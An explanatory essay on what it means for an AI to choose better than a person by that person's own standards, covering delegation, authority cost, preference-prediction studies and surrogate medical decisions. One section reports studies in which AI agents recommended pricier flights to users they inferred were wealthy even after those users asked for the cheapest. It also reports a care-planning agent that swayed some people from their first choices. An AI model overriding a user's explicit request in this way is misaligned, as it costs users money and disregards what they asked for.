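# What it means for an AI to choose better than a person by their own lights

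## What is being claimed when an AI is said to choose better

An AI system chooses better than a person, by that person's own lights, when the option it would pick for them ranks higher than the one they would pick, by a standard that comes from them. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want or what is good for them. It has older roots in welfare economics and moral philosophy, where writers have long disagreed about how far a person's choices show what is good for that person. Everyday versions of the claim, such as "it knows what I want better than I do", leave out the standard, so two people can accept the claim and mean quite different things by it.

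This question now matters in practice because companies sell software that acts for its users. In October 2026, CBS News reported on agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* Such agents can read a user's email, order goods and pay bills. A cybersecurity expert told the reporter that he would love the help but did not trust any of the commercial agents with his accounts, because someone might exploit them or they might exceed their instructions. Even a perfectly secure and obedient agent might not choose better for the user than the user would.

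A complete version of the claim has five parts: a person, a set of options, the option the person would pick, the option the AI would pick, and a benchmark, B, that scores the options. The person and the AI must choose from the same set. If an AI searches four hundred flats and the person looks at six, part of the AI's advantage comes from searching rather than judging. In ordinary conversation, people usually leave out B.

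Suppose Dana can stay near her family on modest pay, move to a distant city for higher pay, or spend a year retraining. Left to herself, she would stay, but an AI with access to her finances and messages would pick the move. The AI has chosen better if B is next year's salary, and worse if B is whatever Dana was going to do anyway. If B is how she will feel about the decision in five years, we don't yet know enough to say which choice is better.

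### Advice, delegation and decision authority

Even if the AI's pick is better, that does not mean the AI should decide. Decision authority is the right to make the choice that takes effect. An AI that only advises Dana recommends the move and explains why, and she then does as she likes. If she delegates, the AI can answer recruiters, bargain over salary and perhaps accept an offer within limits she has set, but she can still call it off. If decision authority is transferred to the AI, its choice takes effect and Dana cannot overrule it.

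*Delegation Rights* (2026) describes delegation fairly exactly for AI agents that use people's online accounts. The agent acts as the user's representative, not as a new account holder, and may do only what the account already allowed and the user has authorized. The user must also be able to withdraw permission and end the agent's access. Without this, according to the paper, delegation begins to resemble transferring the account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the word more broadly and includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it separates delegation, where Dana can stop the AI if she disagrees with it, from a transfer of authority, where her disagreement has no effect.

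However, dismissing an agent does not undo what it has already done. If the agent sent a resignation letter at nine, Dana cannot unsend it by dismissing the agent at noon. Delegating a step that nobody can undo therefore comes close to transferring authority over it.

Advice can also become control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal (a boss) and an agent (a subordinate) each try to learn what the available projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who has learned the facts picks her own favourite. One who hasn't approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because she might do worse by picking blind and the agent's interests overlap with hers at least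 partly. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, although the principal could overrule him every time. If Dana looked into three in ten of her decisions closely enough to judge them, and an AI had the facts on nine in ten, the AI would in effect settle 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of them while Dana approved each one. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that supports managers can acquire real authority in this sense by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even where managers keep the final sign-off.

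Many people want to keep that sign-off. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI agents in everyday life and at work, found that participants distinguished how much of a task the AI carries out from where human authority should remain. In their written answers, they tended to prefer that the AI do much of the work while a person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision.

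An experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, shows what can follow when the AI stays the same and the authority moves. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each participant played three games, each with a different form of help from the same underlying language model:

- The Advisor recommended a move, which the participant could accept or revise.
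- The Coach commented on a move the participant had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, with no veto, though participants decided turn by turn whether to use it.

Participants who used the Delegate thus gave it authority for one turn and could stop using it on the next. When the researchers asked which form of help people would want if they played again, 44% chose the Advisor and 19% the Delegate. Yet the Delegate had the largest estimated effect on trading. Human-only groups in an earlier study had captured 0.537 of the greatest possible joint gain. Access to the Delegate raised that share by an estimated 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the Coach and 0.006 for the Advisor. The Delegate's gain is suggestive at best, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when the researchers corrected for three comparisons. They attribute the gap to participants who changed, overrode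 or ignored good proposals. Time pressure may explain some of it, because the model took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to respond, which left people less time to review its suggestions.

Unlike in most decisions, everyone in the chip game also knew the benchmark in advance. The experimenters told each participant what every colour of chip was worth to them and paid bonuses on the gains. Nobody has told Dana what living near her family is worth to her. The game's benchmark counted trading gains and gave no weight to the wish for control that many participants expressed.

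### What "by their own lights" adds

Judging a choice by a person's own lights means using a standard drawn from that person's own attitudes. The economist John Harsanyi gave a classic statement of the idea: in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." De Vita quotes this in *Individual preferences and social justice* in order to dispute it. On this standard, "better" does not mean what experts or the state would prefer. A government short of nurses might have good reasons to rank retraining first for Dana, but that ranking would not be based on Dana's own attitudes.

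An expert can supply facts that help a person reach their own aims. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes a man named Ron who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing it is the best treatment, when medicine A would work and B would do very little. Harsanyi calls Ron's preference for B mistaken and says that his informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. The doctor supplies the medical fact, but the aim of getting well is Ron's. A person can therefore choose the worse option by their own standard. Without some such gap between what people choose and what they are trying to achieve, the claim that an AI could choose better by their lights would make little sense.

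Critics doubt that a person's wants deserve so much weight. De Vita finds Harsanyi's principle disturbing as an account of the quality of a life. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives one reason to worry, drawn from the economist Amartya Sen. People who have had few opportunities may adapt to their situation and want less than they could reasonably hope for. An AI that faithfully served their wants would then help keep them in that situation.

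Even people who accept the principle face another difficulty, because "their own lights" does not specify which of the person's attitudes should count. Dana wants to stay. In five years she may regret staying, or be relieved that she did. She may also believe, on reflection, that she has made too many of her decisions out of caution. Her present want, her later judgment and her considered values are all hers, and they may favour different options. The economist Sugden quotes a similarly loose phrase, "as judged by themselves", from Thaler and Sunstein's work on steering people's choices. Sunstein (2017) concedes this looseness in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*.

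### Five benchmarks

Most versions of the claim rely on one of the following benchmarks, often without naming it.

- Predicted choice is the option the person would have picked if left to choose. On this benchmark an AI choosing for Dana should pick staying, whatever else it knows about her.
- Corrected choice is what the person would pick once someone has removed identifiable mistakes, such as a misread price. If Dana has misread the salary on offer in the distant city, what counts is the choice she would make with the right figure in front of her.
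- Reported satisfaction is the person's own rating of the result after the choice has been made. Dana has to live with an option for a while before she can give one, and she will never live with the other two under the same conditions.
- Idealized preference is what the person would want for themselves if fully informed and thinking clearly. It asks much more than a corrected salary figure, because Dana would have to understand what each of the three lives would be like and weigh them without confusion.
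- A welfare measure is a score of how well a person's life goes, such as money gained, health or a well-being index. Someone else can calculate it without asking Dana whether she cares about the thing it measures.

Several of these resemble items on Gabriel's list of things an AI could align with. He describes revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour shows they prefer), informed preferences (what they would want if rational and informed) and well-being (what is objectively best for them). He also lists instructions and expressed intentions, which matter less here because the claim is about a choice the AI makes for someone, not how well it follows orders. His last item is values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do. This is also a separate issue, because stealing, for example, might be in Dana's interest and still be wrong.

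Welfare measures don't always match what is better for a person "by their own lights". A score based on income reflects Dana's attitudes reasonably well if she cares about money above everything else. If she cares more about her parents, the score may show that moving makes her richer, but not that moving is better by her standard. Welfare measures still belong on the list because researchers can often observe money or health directly, whereas nobody can observe what a fully informed Dana would want.

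### Authority cost

Once someone has fixed a benchmark, a single number can express how the two picks compare. The authority cost is the expected amount by which the AI's pick outscores the person's pick:

authority cost = E[B(AI's pick) − B(person's pick)]

E[ ] means an expected value, an average weighted by probability, and is unrelated to the E in Aghion and Tirole's model. We use an average because nobody knows exactly how a job or a city will turn out, and often nobody knows for certain what the person or the AI would pick. The calculation can cover a single decision, such as Dana's, or a class of decisions, such as every insurance policy she buys.

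A positive value means that the person can expect a lower score on that benchmark if their own pick takes effect instead of the AI's. A negative value means that they can expect a lower score if they hand over the decision. Zero means that neither does better on average. The two may always agree, or they may differ only over options with equal scores. It may also be that the AI does much better half the time and much worse the other half, which would matter a great deal to someone who faces the decision only once.

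The formula requires B to measure how much better one option is than another, not just rank them. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes a related point about the gap between an AI delegate's objective and the welfare of the person it serves: subtracting one from the other is meaningful only if both are on a common scale. Authority cost applies one benchmark to both picks, which helps, but the same ranking can still give a positive or negative result depending on the distances between scores. Suppose the person always picks the second-ranked of three options, while the AI picks the first half the time and the third the other half. If the options score 10, 1 and 0, the authority cost is 5 − 1 = 4. If they score 10, 9 and 0, it is 5 − 9 = −4.

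It also matters whether "the person's pick" means their pick before or after hearing the AI's advice. If Dana listens to the case for moving and changes her mind, her pick matches the AI's and she has given up no authority. A large gap between the two picks before advice is therefore a reason to offer advice. An argument for transferring the decision to the AI would need a gap that remains after advice, as may have happened with the participants in the chip game who overrode their Advisor.

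People's willingness to hand over a decision is weak evidence about the size of the gap. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between an AI agent that used their stated preferences and one that used preferences inferred from their choices. The researchers scored each agent by its match rate, the share of a person's actual choices that it predicted correctly. Among participants for whom one agent had a higher match rate, 56% delegated to that agent, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Yet 82% of all participants chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most acted sensibly on beliefs that were often wrong. The experiment did not test whether people judge any better when choosing between an agent and themselves.

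## Predicted choice: what the person would have picked

The predicted-choice benchmark scores the option the person would have picked as 1 and every other option as 0. Dana would have stayed near her family, so an AI that picks the distant city scores 0, no matter how much richer the move would have made her. An AI's average score over many decisions is its match rate.

Nobody needs an experiment to find the person's own score. Whatever she picks is what she would have picked, so she scores 1 every time, and the formula for authority cost reduces to:

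authority cost = match rate − 1

An AI that matches 74% of a person's choices has an authority cost of −0.26. A perfect predictor has an authority cost of zero, the highest possible value. No AI can choose better than the person, because her choice is the correct answer by definition.

The AI can save a person time and effort. Suppose it makes a hundred routine purchases, matches her choice on 95 of them and saves her five minutes on each. She gains 500 minutes and ends up with five things she would not have bought. She comes out ahead if each wrong purchase causes her less than 100 minutes' worth of trouble. The match rate leaves out both the time saved and the trouble caused. It also counts the wrong brand of rice and the wrong house as one miss each, so an AI could match someone on 99 decisions out of 100 and still do great harm if the miss was the house.

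### Why noise seems to lift the ceiling

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which can make an AI appear to outperform them. Suppose someone repeatedly faces the same two options and picks her favourite with probability 0.8 each time, regardless of her earlier choices. Two of her choices agree if both are the favourite (0.8² = 0.64) or if neither is (0.2² = 0.04), so her test-retest agreement, or how often she repeats an earlier answer, is 68%. An AI that always names the favourite matches 80% of her choices, so it predicts her better than her own earlier answer does.

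If she picks the favourite with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, the AI's lead over her earlier answer is p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p). The lead is zero if she always picks the favourite (p = 1) or chooses at random (p = 0.5), and is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when p is 0.75.

However, 68% is not the person's score. It is the score of her old answer when someone uses it to forecast her new one. On predicted choice she still scores 100% and the AI 80%. The AI wins only if the benchmark changes from the choice she makes to a stable preference behind it:

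| What counts as correct | AI that always names the favourite | The person | Authority cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option she picks this time | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Her favourite option | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

The AI and the person make the same picks in both rows, yet the authority cost changes sign.

Removing noise from a person's judgments can improve them when there is a correct answer outside the person's head. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied clinicians who combine several cues into a diagnosis and set out the conditions under which a mathematical model of a clinician gives more valid predictions than the clinician. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) report in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* that several meta-analyses have since supported replacing a judge with a model of that judge. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so researchers can check the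 clinician and the model against the same fact. There is no such fact for Dana's decision to stay unless someone can show that she has a settled preference which her choices only approximate.

When people answer the same question differently at different times, they may be doing so on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), participants answered the same questions several times, sometimes far apart and sometimes in a row, and the researchers told them when a question was about to repeat. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 71% gave different answers even when the repeats came in a row. Forgetting cannot easily explain that, and some people may have been mixing their answers deliberately. Similarly, someone who orders curry four days out of five and soup on the fifth may like variety. An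 AI that ordered her curry every day would match 80% of her lunches but take away the variety.

A person's favourite can also change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people to compare pairs of patients who might receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs across ten sessions. Models trained on a person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some participants had changed how they decided. Such people may have no single stable preference for the AI to find.

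### How well AI systems predict choices

The cleanest test so far is the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. The researchers asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later chose from 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the AI's predictions. Each person's bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, either their own or an AI's, so everyone had a reason to choose sincerely and write helpful instructions.

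The AI agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, differed only in the information they had about the person. The researchers also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to the same earlier choices.

| Basis for the prediction | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| AI with no personal data | 65% |
| AI with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| AI with instructions that another AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
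| AI with the person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Standard risk model fitted to the 13 earlier choices | 75% |

Personal data thus raised an AI's accuracy by at most ten points over guessing without it. The one-point difference between the risk model and the AI given the same choices could be due to chance. Easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, inflated all the averages. The AI given past choices got 99% of these right but only 69% of the hard ones. An AI given two well-chosen past decisions did as well as one given the person's written instructions. People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words, since the instructions an AI wrote for them worked better than their own.

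People were harder to predict when their choices violated expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For example, a participant might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances fell to 25% and 20%. The theory rules out this switch because both chances shrank by the same factor. The researchers counted up to four such patterns per participant. Each additional pattern went with a drop of 4.1 points in the match rate of the AI given written instructions, and 2.6 points for the AI given past choices.

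How good 74% accuracy is depends on how much of people's behaviour can be predicted at all. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) explains that a better model could remove some prediction error, but the rest is noise that no model can remove, so the same accuracy can be excellent in one domain and poor in another. The lottery experiment altered the earlier questions instead of repeating them exactly, so it doesn't show how often people give the same answer to the same question. Several of its hard lotteries came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, in which most people changed their answers, so noise probably accounts for a fair share of the wrong predictions.

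Park, Zou and colleagues did collect repeat answers in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). The 1,052 American adults in their study gave a two-hour interview to an AI interviewer, then completed surveys and experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 received different parts of this material and tried to answer as each person would on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers to the questions they were testing.

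With demographic details alone, the AI matched the person's answer 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% that comes from always naming the most common answer. With the interview and the other survey answers, it reached 72.8%. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

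Researchers often divide the AI's accuracy by the test-retest figure, which here gives about 92%. The result is easy to mistake for plain accuracy. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the 85% reported in an earlier version of the interview study was such a ratio. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites what appears to be that 85% as plain accuracy. The ratio also treats test-retest agreement as the most an AI could achieve, but the AI in the 80% example would exceed it, scoring 80/68, or 118%.

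For questions with two options, agreement of 79.5% would put the true ceiling between 79.5% and about 88%. It would be 79.5% if people were certain about some questions and answered the rest at random, and about 88% if they wavered slightly and equally on all of them. Many survey questions have more than two options, so this range is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the AI had more room to improve than the 92% implies.

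The gains also disappeared when money was at stake. Park and colleagues' participants played five economic games in which they decided, for example, how much to give to another player or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys added. Guessing the group average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The researchers attribute the failure to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the simulated people chose options that earned them more money than the real people's choices did.

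Peng and colleagues found weaker results over a much wider range of questions. They built "digital twins", AI models of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. The 164 outcomes ranged from willingness to share a news article to the likelihood of applying for a job. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.20. The researchers also measured accuracy by how close the answers were, rather than whether they matched exactly, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Accuracy was 0.748 for the full twins and 0.746 for versions that had only demographic data, a difference well within chance. Random answers scored 0.629.

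The 500 answers did help slightly, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. Peng and colleagues also tested older models than Park and colleagues did. Still, the three experiments fit a pattern in which personal data helps most when it resembles what is being predicted. Past lottery choices predicted new lottery choices, and stated attitudes predicted other stated attitudes. Neither interviews about people's lives nor hundreds of answers on other subjects helped much in predicting behaviour in a new setting. Three years of Dana's grocery purchases may therefore do little to help an AI predict whether she would leave her family.

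Even an AI with a flawless record could be wrong about new decisions. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI that may misread which options are on offer. They prove that all of its recommendations can agree with a person's preferences even though it ranks the options differently than she does. If the AI later reads a set of options differently, its recommendations could stop matching her preferences.

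### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Medicine has used predicted choice as its official standard for decades. When adults lose the capacity to decide about their own treatment, the law in most American states directs doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative. Under the "substituted judgment" standard, the surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided. In many countries the surrogate may not simply do what seems best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances if able to decide, and a moral claim, that this choice is the right one.

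The ceiling matters less in these cases because the patient makes no choice for the AI to compete with. The alternative is a relative's guess, which an AI can beat because relatives often guess wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed.

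Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where both could be compared, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The surrogates scored ten points above the review's average, probably because these scenarios were easier, which is a reason to be careful when comparing match rates across studies.

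Surrogates can also match most patients' choices without being able to tell the patients apart. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they agreed 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so somebody who said "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. The surrogates mostly knew what patients in general want, and could hardly pick out the few who wanted something else, for whom a prediction that respects their choice matters most.

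Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalized predictor, a language model trained on a patient's own writings and other records to estimate which treatment that patient would choose. They cite an early prototype by another group that was correct up to 70.6% of the time, which its developers consider at least as good as typical surrogates. But such figures can vary a lot with the choice of scenarios, so the prototype's lead over the surrogates' 68% average is too small to show which is more accurate.

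Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model is unnecessary if the patient's records contain evidence of what they wanted, because doctors can read that evidence directly and in context. If the records contain no such evidence, the model is unhelpful, because it will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. But records can also contain evidence that bears on a question without answering it. Park and colleagues found that their interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A relative or a doctor with time to read everything could draw many of the same inferences, so the model's advantage there may be speed. Marchegiani's objection still applies to the remaining half of the questions, where the interviews gave no basis for an answer.

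Nobody can check the prediction for an actual incapacitated patient. As Earp and colleagues point out, the patient may have left no record and cannot answer now. Even a patient who recovers may have changed by then. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined situations, which may differ from what those people would choose if they became ill.

Agreement can also mislead if the patient talks to the AI before losing capacity. In a study of an AI agent for planning future care, people agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, the researcher Choo cautions against treating this as a measure of success, because people may have gone along with the agent. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant came to agree with it.

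Shalowitz and colleagues also ask whether it matters more which decision someone makes for a patient or who makes it. Better prediction cannot settle this question. A patient might prefer her daughter's guess to a more accurate one from an AI. If so, letting the AI decide in order to match her treatment choice would go against her choice of decision-maker.

### When agents act on what they infer

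People who can predict what someone would pick don't always pick it for them. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We’re So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023) describes an experiment by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich in which people learned how strangers chose between simple gambles. They then predicted the strangers' choices correctly about 80% of the time, but when choosing for the strangers, they matched those choices only 76% of the time. According to the researchers, their own preferences and their ideas about what the stranger ought to choose interfered.

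AI agents can also depart from a person's choice, even when the person has told them what to aim for. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or email inboxes of 32 invented users, half wealthy and half in financial trouble. Each agent recommended five options from a fixed list of flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes, but did not buy anything. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users who had made identical requests. The largest gap on flights was $198, for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that saw only emails, with no financial profile, still inferred who was wealthy and recommended more expensive flights to them, though the gap was on average about a third as large.

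Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy people is not always a fault by the predicted-choice benchmark. They may well pick such flights themselves, and if so, an agent that takes their wealth into account will match their choices more often. The study had no real users, so it had no actual choices to match, and the researchers say it cannot show whether the more expensive recommendations left anyone worse off.

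When users asked for the cheapest flight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for the others, although the list included a ticket for $91. The agents rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else. The researchers suspect that a model may judge what counts as cheap by what it thinks the user can easily afford. Even if it estimates a user's wealth correctly, it might still be wrong about what she would buy, because she has just asked for the cheapest flight.

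The gap varies widely between models. On the same request, it was only $21 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the Claude model had the largest gap overall. When users gave a maximum price in dollars, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception. A user can therefore do a lot to keep an agent from guessing at her budget by stating a maximum price.

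An agent that followed instructions to the letter would not always match the person's choice either. *Should I State or Should I Show?* gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. To match her choice, an agent has to fill in what she left out without overriding what she said. Models differ in how they do this. In the lottery experiment, written instructions and past choices sometimes pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time when it ran on Claude and 49% of the time when it ran on GPT-5.4.

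### Repeating the person's mistakes

The main objection to predicted choice is that an AI that predicts a person perfectly will repeat all of that person's errors. Harsanyi's pneumonia patient, Ron, asks for the medicine that will barely help him. An AI that predicts Ron perfectly would order that medicine and get a perfect score of 1. If Dana would stay home because she misread the salary on offer in the distant city, the AI would also choose for her to stay.

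The benchmark fails here as an account of what is good for Ron, and better prediction would not help. But acting on the objection requires a way to tell Ron's mistakes from his preferences, which the match rate does not provide. The corrected-choice benchmark must define which choices count as errors. Without that definition, an AI that departs from what people would pick cannot tell whether it is correcting their mistakes or overruling their preferences.

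Current systems illustrate the danger, because when they fail to match people's choices, they usually aren't correcting a mistake. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulated participants tended to choose whatever earned them the most money. In one of these, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else, and earns the most by sharing nothing. If a person gives away half because she wants to share, an AI that kept all the money for her would leave her richer but misjudge what she wanted. After the researchers trained a model on other people's choices, it made the opposite error and contributed too much.

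People also sometimes have good reason to want their own choice, right or wrong. Substituted judgment exists partly to stop doctors and relatives from calling a patient's choice a mistake and replacing her values with their own. Even this standard allows a little correction. Those deciding for her disregard what she says in delirium and choose what she would if she had the capacity to decide, whether or not that choice is wise.

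The objection is stronger in practice than in theory, because a real predictor's record of a person's choices goes out of date. People who choose for themselves sometimes discover their errors. Suppose Dana buys the same travel insurance every year until the company rejects a claim, after which she reads the terms and switches. A perfect predictor would switch when she would have, but a real one learns from her past choices, and once it has been buying the insurance for several years, it has no recent ones to learn from. It may go on repeating a mistake that she would have stopped making, and nobody could detect this from its match rate, because she is no longer making choices to compare with its picks. Dana could guard against that by making some of the decisions herself before looking at the AI's pick and then comparing the two, though this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed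 to save her.

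## Corrected choice: what the person would pick without mistakes

The corrected-choice benchmark scores options by what a person would pick with her mistakes corrected. Suppose Dana plans to stay near her family partly because she thinks the job in the distant city pays $60,000, when the offer letter lists $90,000. If she would take the job after rereading the letter, moving scores 1 and staying scores 0, so an AI that picks the move has an authority cost of +1. If she would stay at either salary, the scores swap and the same pick has an authority cost of −1. An AI can therefore score higher than the person on this benchmark, which it could never do on predicted choice.

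It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake, because people readily apply the word to choices they merely dislike. Sunstein reports in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that some opponents of paternalism argue that people who eat brownies and fudge may really like them. *Process rationality and human wellbeing* describes a related complaint by the economist Mario Rizzo, that many behavioural economists no longer believe people are rational but still use rationality as the standard for how people ought to behave.

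Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, points out that this can become circular, because they then infer the true preferences from the choices they have not called mistakes. He instead defines a mistake as a choice in which the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and would have picked another option on the menu if she had understood them correctly.

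In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers, and picks the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, which she prefers to apples. If she would pick the red box after looking again, she has made a mistake. If she likes pears better than apples, she has picked the right box for the wrong reason. Nobody has to decide whether apples are better than pears. Bernheim calls a choice between fruits a direct judgment, because Norma wants the fruit for its own sake, and a choice between boxes an indirect one, because a box is only a way to get the fruit. Only indirect judgments can be mistaken in his sense. If Norma wants fruit only for how it will make her feel, her choice between fruits is indirect too, and she can be wrong about it. Bernheim also argues that later regret doesn't prove a mistake, because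 relying on it favours the later perspective over the earlier one for no good reason.

By this definition, an AI may correct Dana's reading of the salary, but not the weight she gives to her parents. If it judges her too cautious, it has to find a false belief behind the caution, such as an overestimate of how often people lose new jobs.

### Comparing choices across framings

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel turned this idea into a general method. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition", or framing. A framing is a feature of the situation, such as the order of the list or which option is the default, that may affect what a person picks but that someone choosing on her behalf would treat as irrelevant. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation.

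The method begins with her choices under different framings, either observed or predicted. The analyst then removes the situations in which she demonstrably misunderstood her options. The evidence can be ordinary, such as her admission that she misread something or a simple test of her knowledge. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a man who picks x when someone describes the options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we would trust his choice of x.

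The remaining choices produce a ranking by a strict rule:

x beats y if, in every remaining situation (X, d) where both are available, y is not in C(X, d)

In words, x beats y only if she never picks y when she could have had x.

Suppose Dana's employer asks how much of her pay should go into a pension. The form always lists 3%, 6% and 12%, with one already ticked, and she can change the selection.

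| Rate already ticked | Rate Dana chooses |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 6% | 6% |
| 12% | 3% |

Dana never chooses 12%, so 3% and 6% both rank above it. She sometimes picks 3% over 6% and sometimes the reverse, so those two have no ranking. If she would have chosen 3% and an AI would enrol her at 6%, the authority cost is therefore undefined rather than zero.

Now suppose a short quiz shows that when 6% was ticked, Dana thought the figure included her employer's contribution. The analyst would drop that row. Dana picks 3% in both remaining rows, so 3% now beats 6% and the AI's pick is the worse one.

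Without the quiz, counting Dana's choices doesn't settle the matter, even though she chose 3% on two forms out of three. Bernheim and Rangel warn against this kind of counting. The number of framings is arbitrary, since the employer could print five more versions with 6% ticked, and the rare framing might be the one in which people understand their options best. Asking Dana which form she would rather use doesn't settle it either, because her answer would be another choice with its own framing.

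The method can sometimes give a range where it cannot give a ranking. Bernheim's example is someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the framing, so he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. If an AI buys it for $2 when she would not have bought it, the authority cost is between $1 and $3. If the AI pays $4, the authority cost is between −$1 and $1, and we can't say who chose better.

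Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, however inconsistent the person is. They also prove that it settles more comparisons than any other ranking that never overrules a choice. A ranking overrules a choice if it places something else on the menu above an option she picked in one of the situations the analyst has kept. An AI therefore cannot outscore a choice that the analyst has kept. The authority cost can be positive only where the analyst has found a misunderstanding and discarded the person's choice, so the case for the AI depends on that step.

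Excluding more choices as mistakes can settle more comparisons but never fewer, so anyone who wants a definite verdict has a reason to find mistakes. As a safeguard, Bernheim and Rangel require the analyst to state which choices she excluded and why, so that others can put them back and see what changes. For a second safeguard, Bernheim imagines an economist who says that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but acts out of habit. If Norman wouldn't order the salad in any setting, Bernheim suspects that the economist has made the preference up.

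### A health plan that costs more whatever happens

Health insurance provides the clearest real cases of error. In the United States, an employee typically pays a fixed premium and then covers her own medical bills up to a limit called the deductible. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a $1,000 deductible and the other has a $500 deductible and costs $800 a year more. The second plan can save her at most $500 on bills, so it leaves her $300 to $800 worse off, depending on how much care she needs. Economists say that the first plan dominates the second.

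Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of an American firm where nearly every low-deductible plan was dominated in this way. Most chose a dominated plan. Their extra spending equaled 24% of their chosen plans' premiums, and low-income employees were more likely to make the mistake. Most did not switch to a better plan the following year. An AI that matched their choices would have re-enrolled most of them in the same dominated plans.

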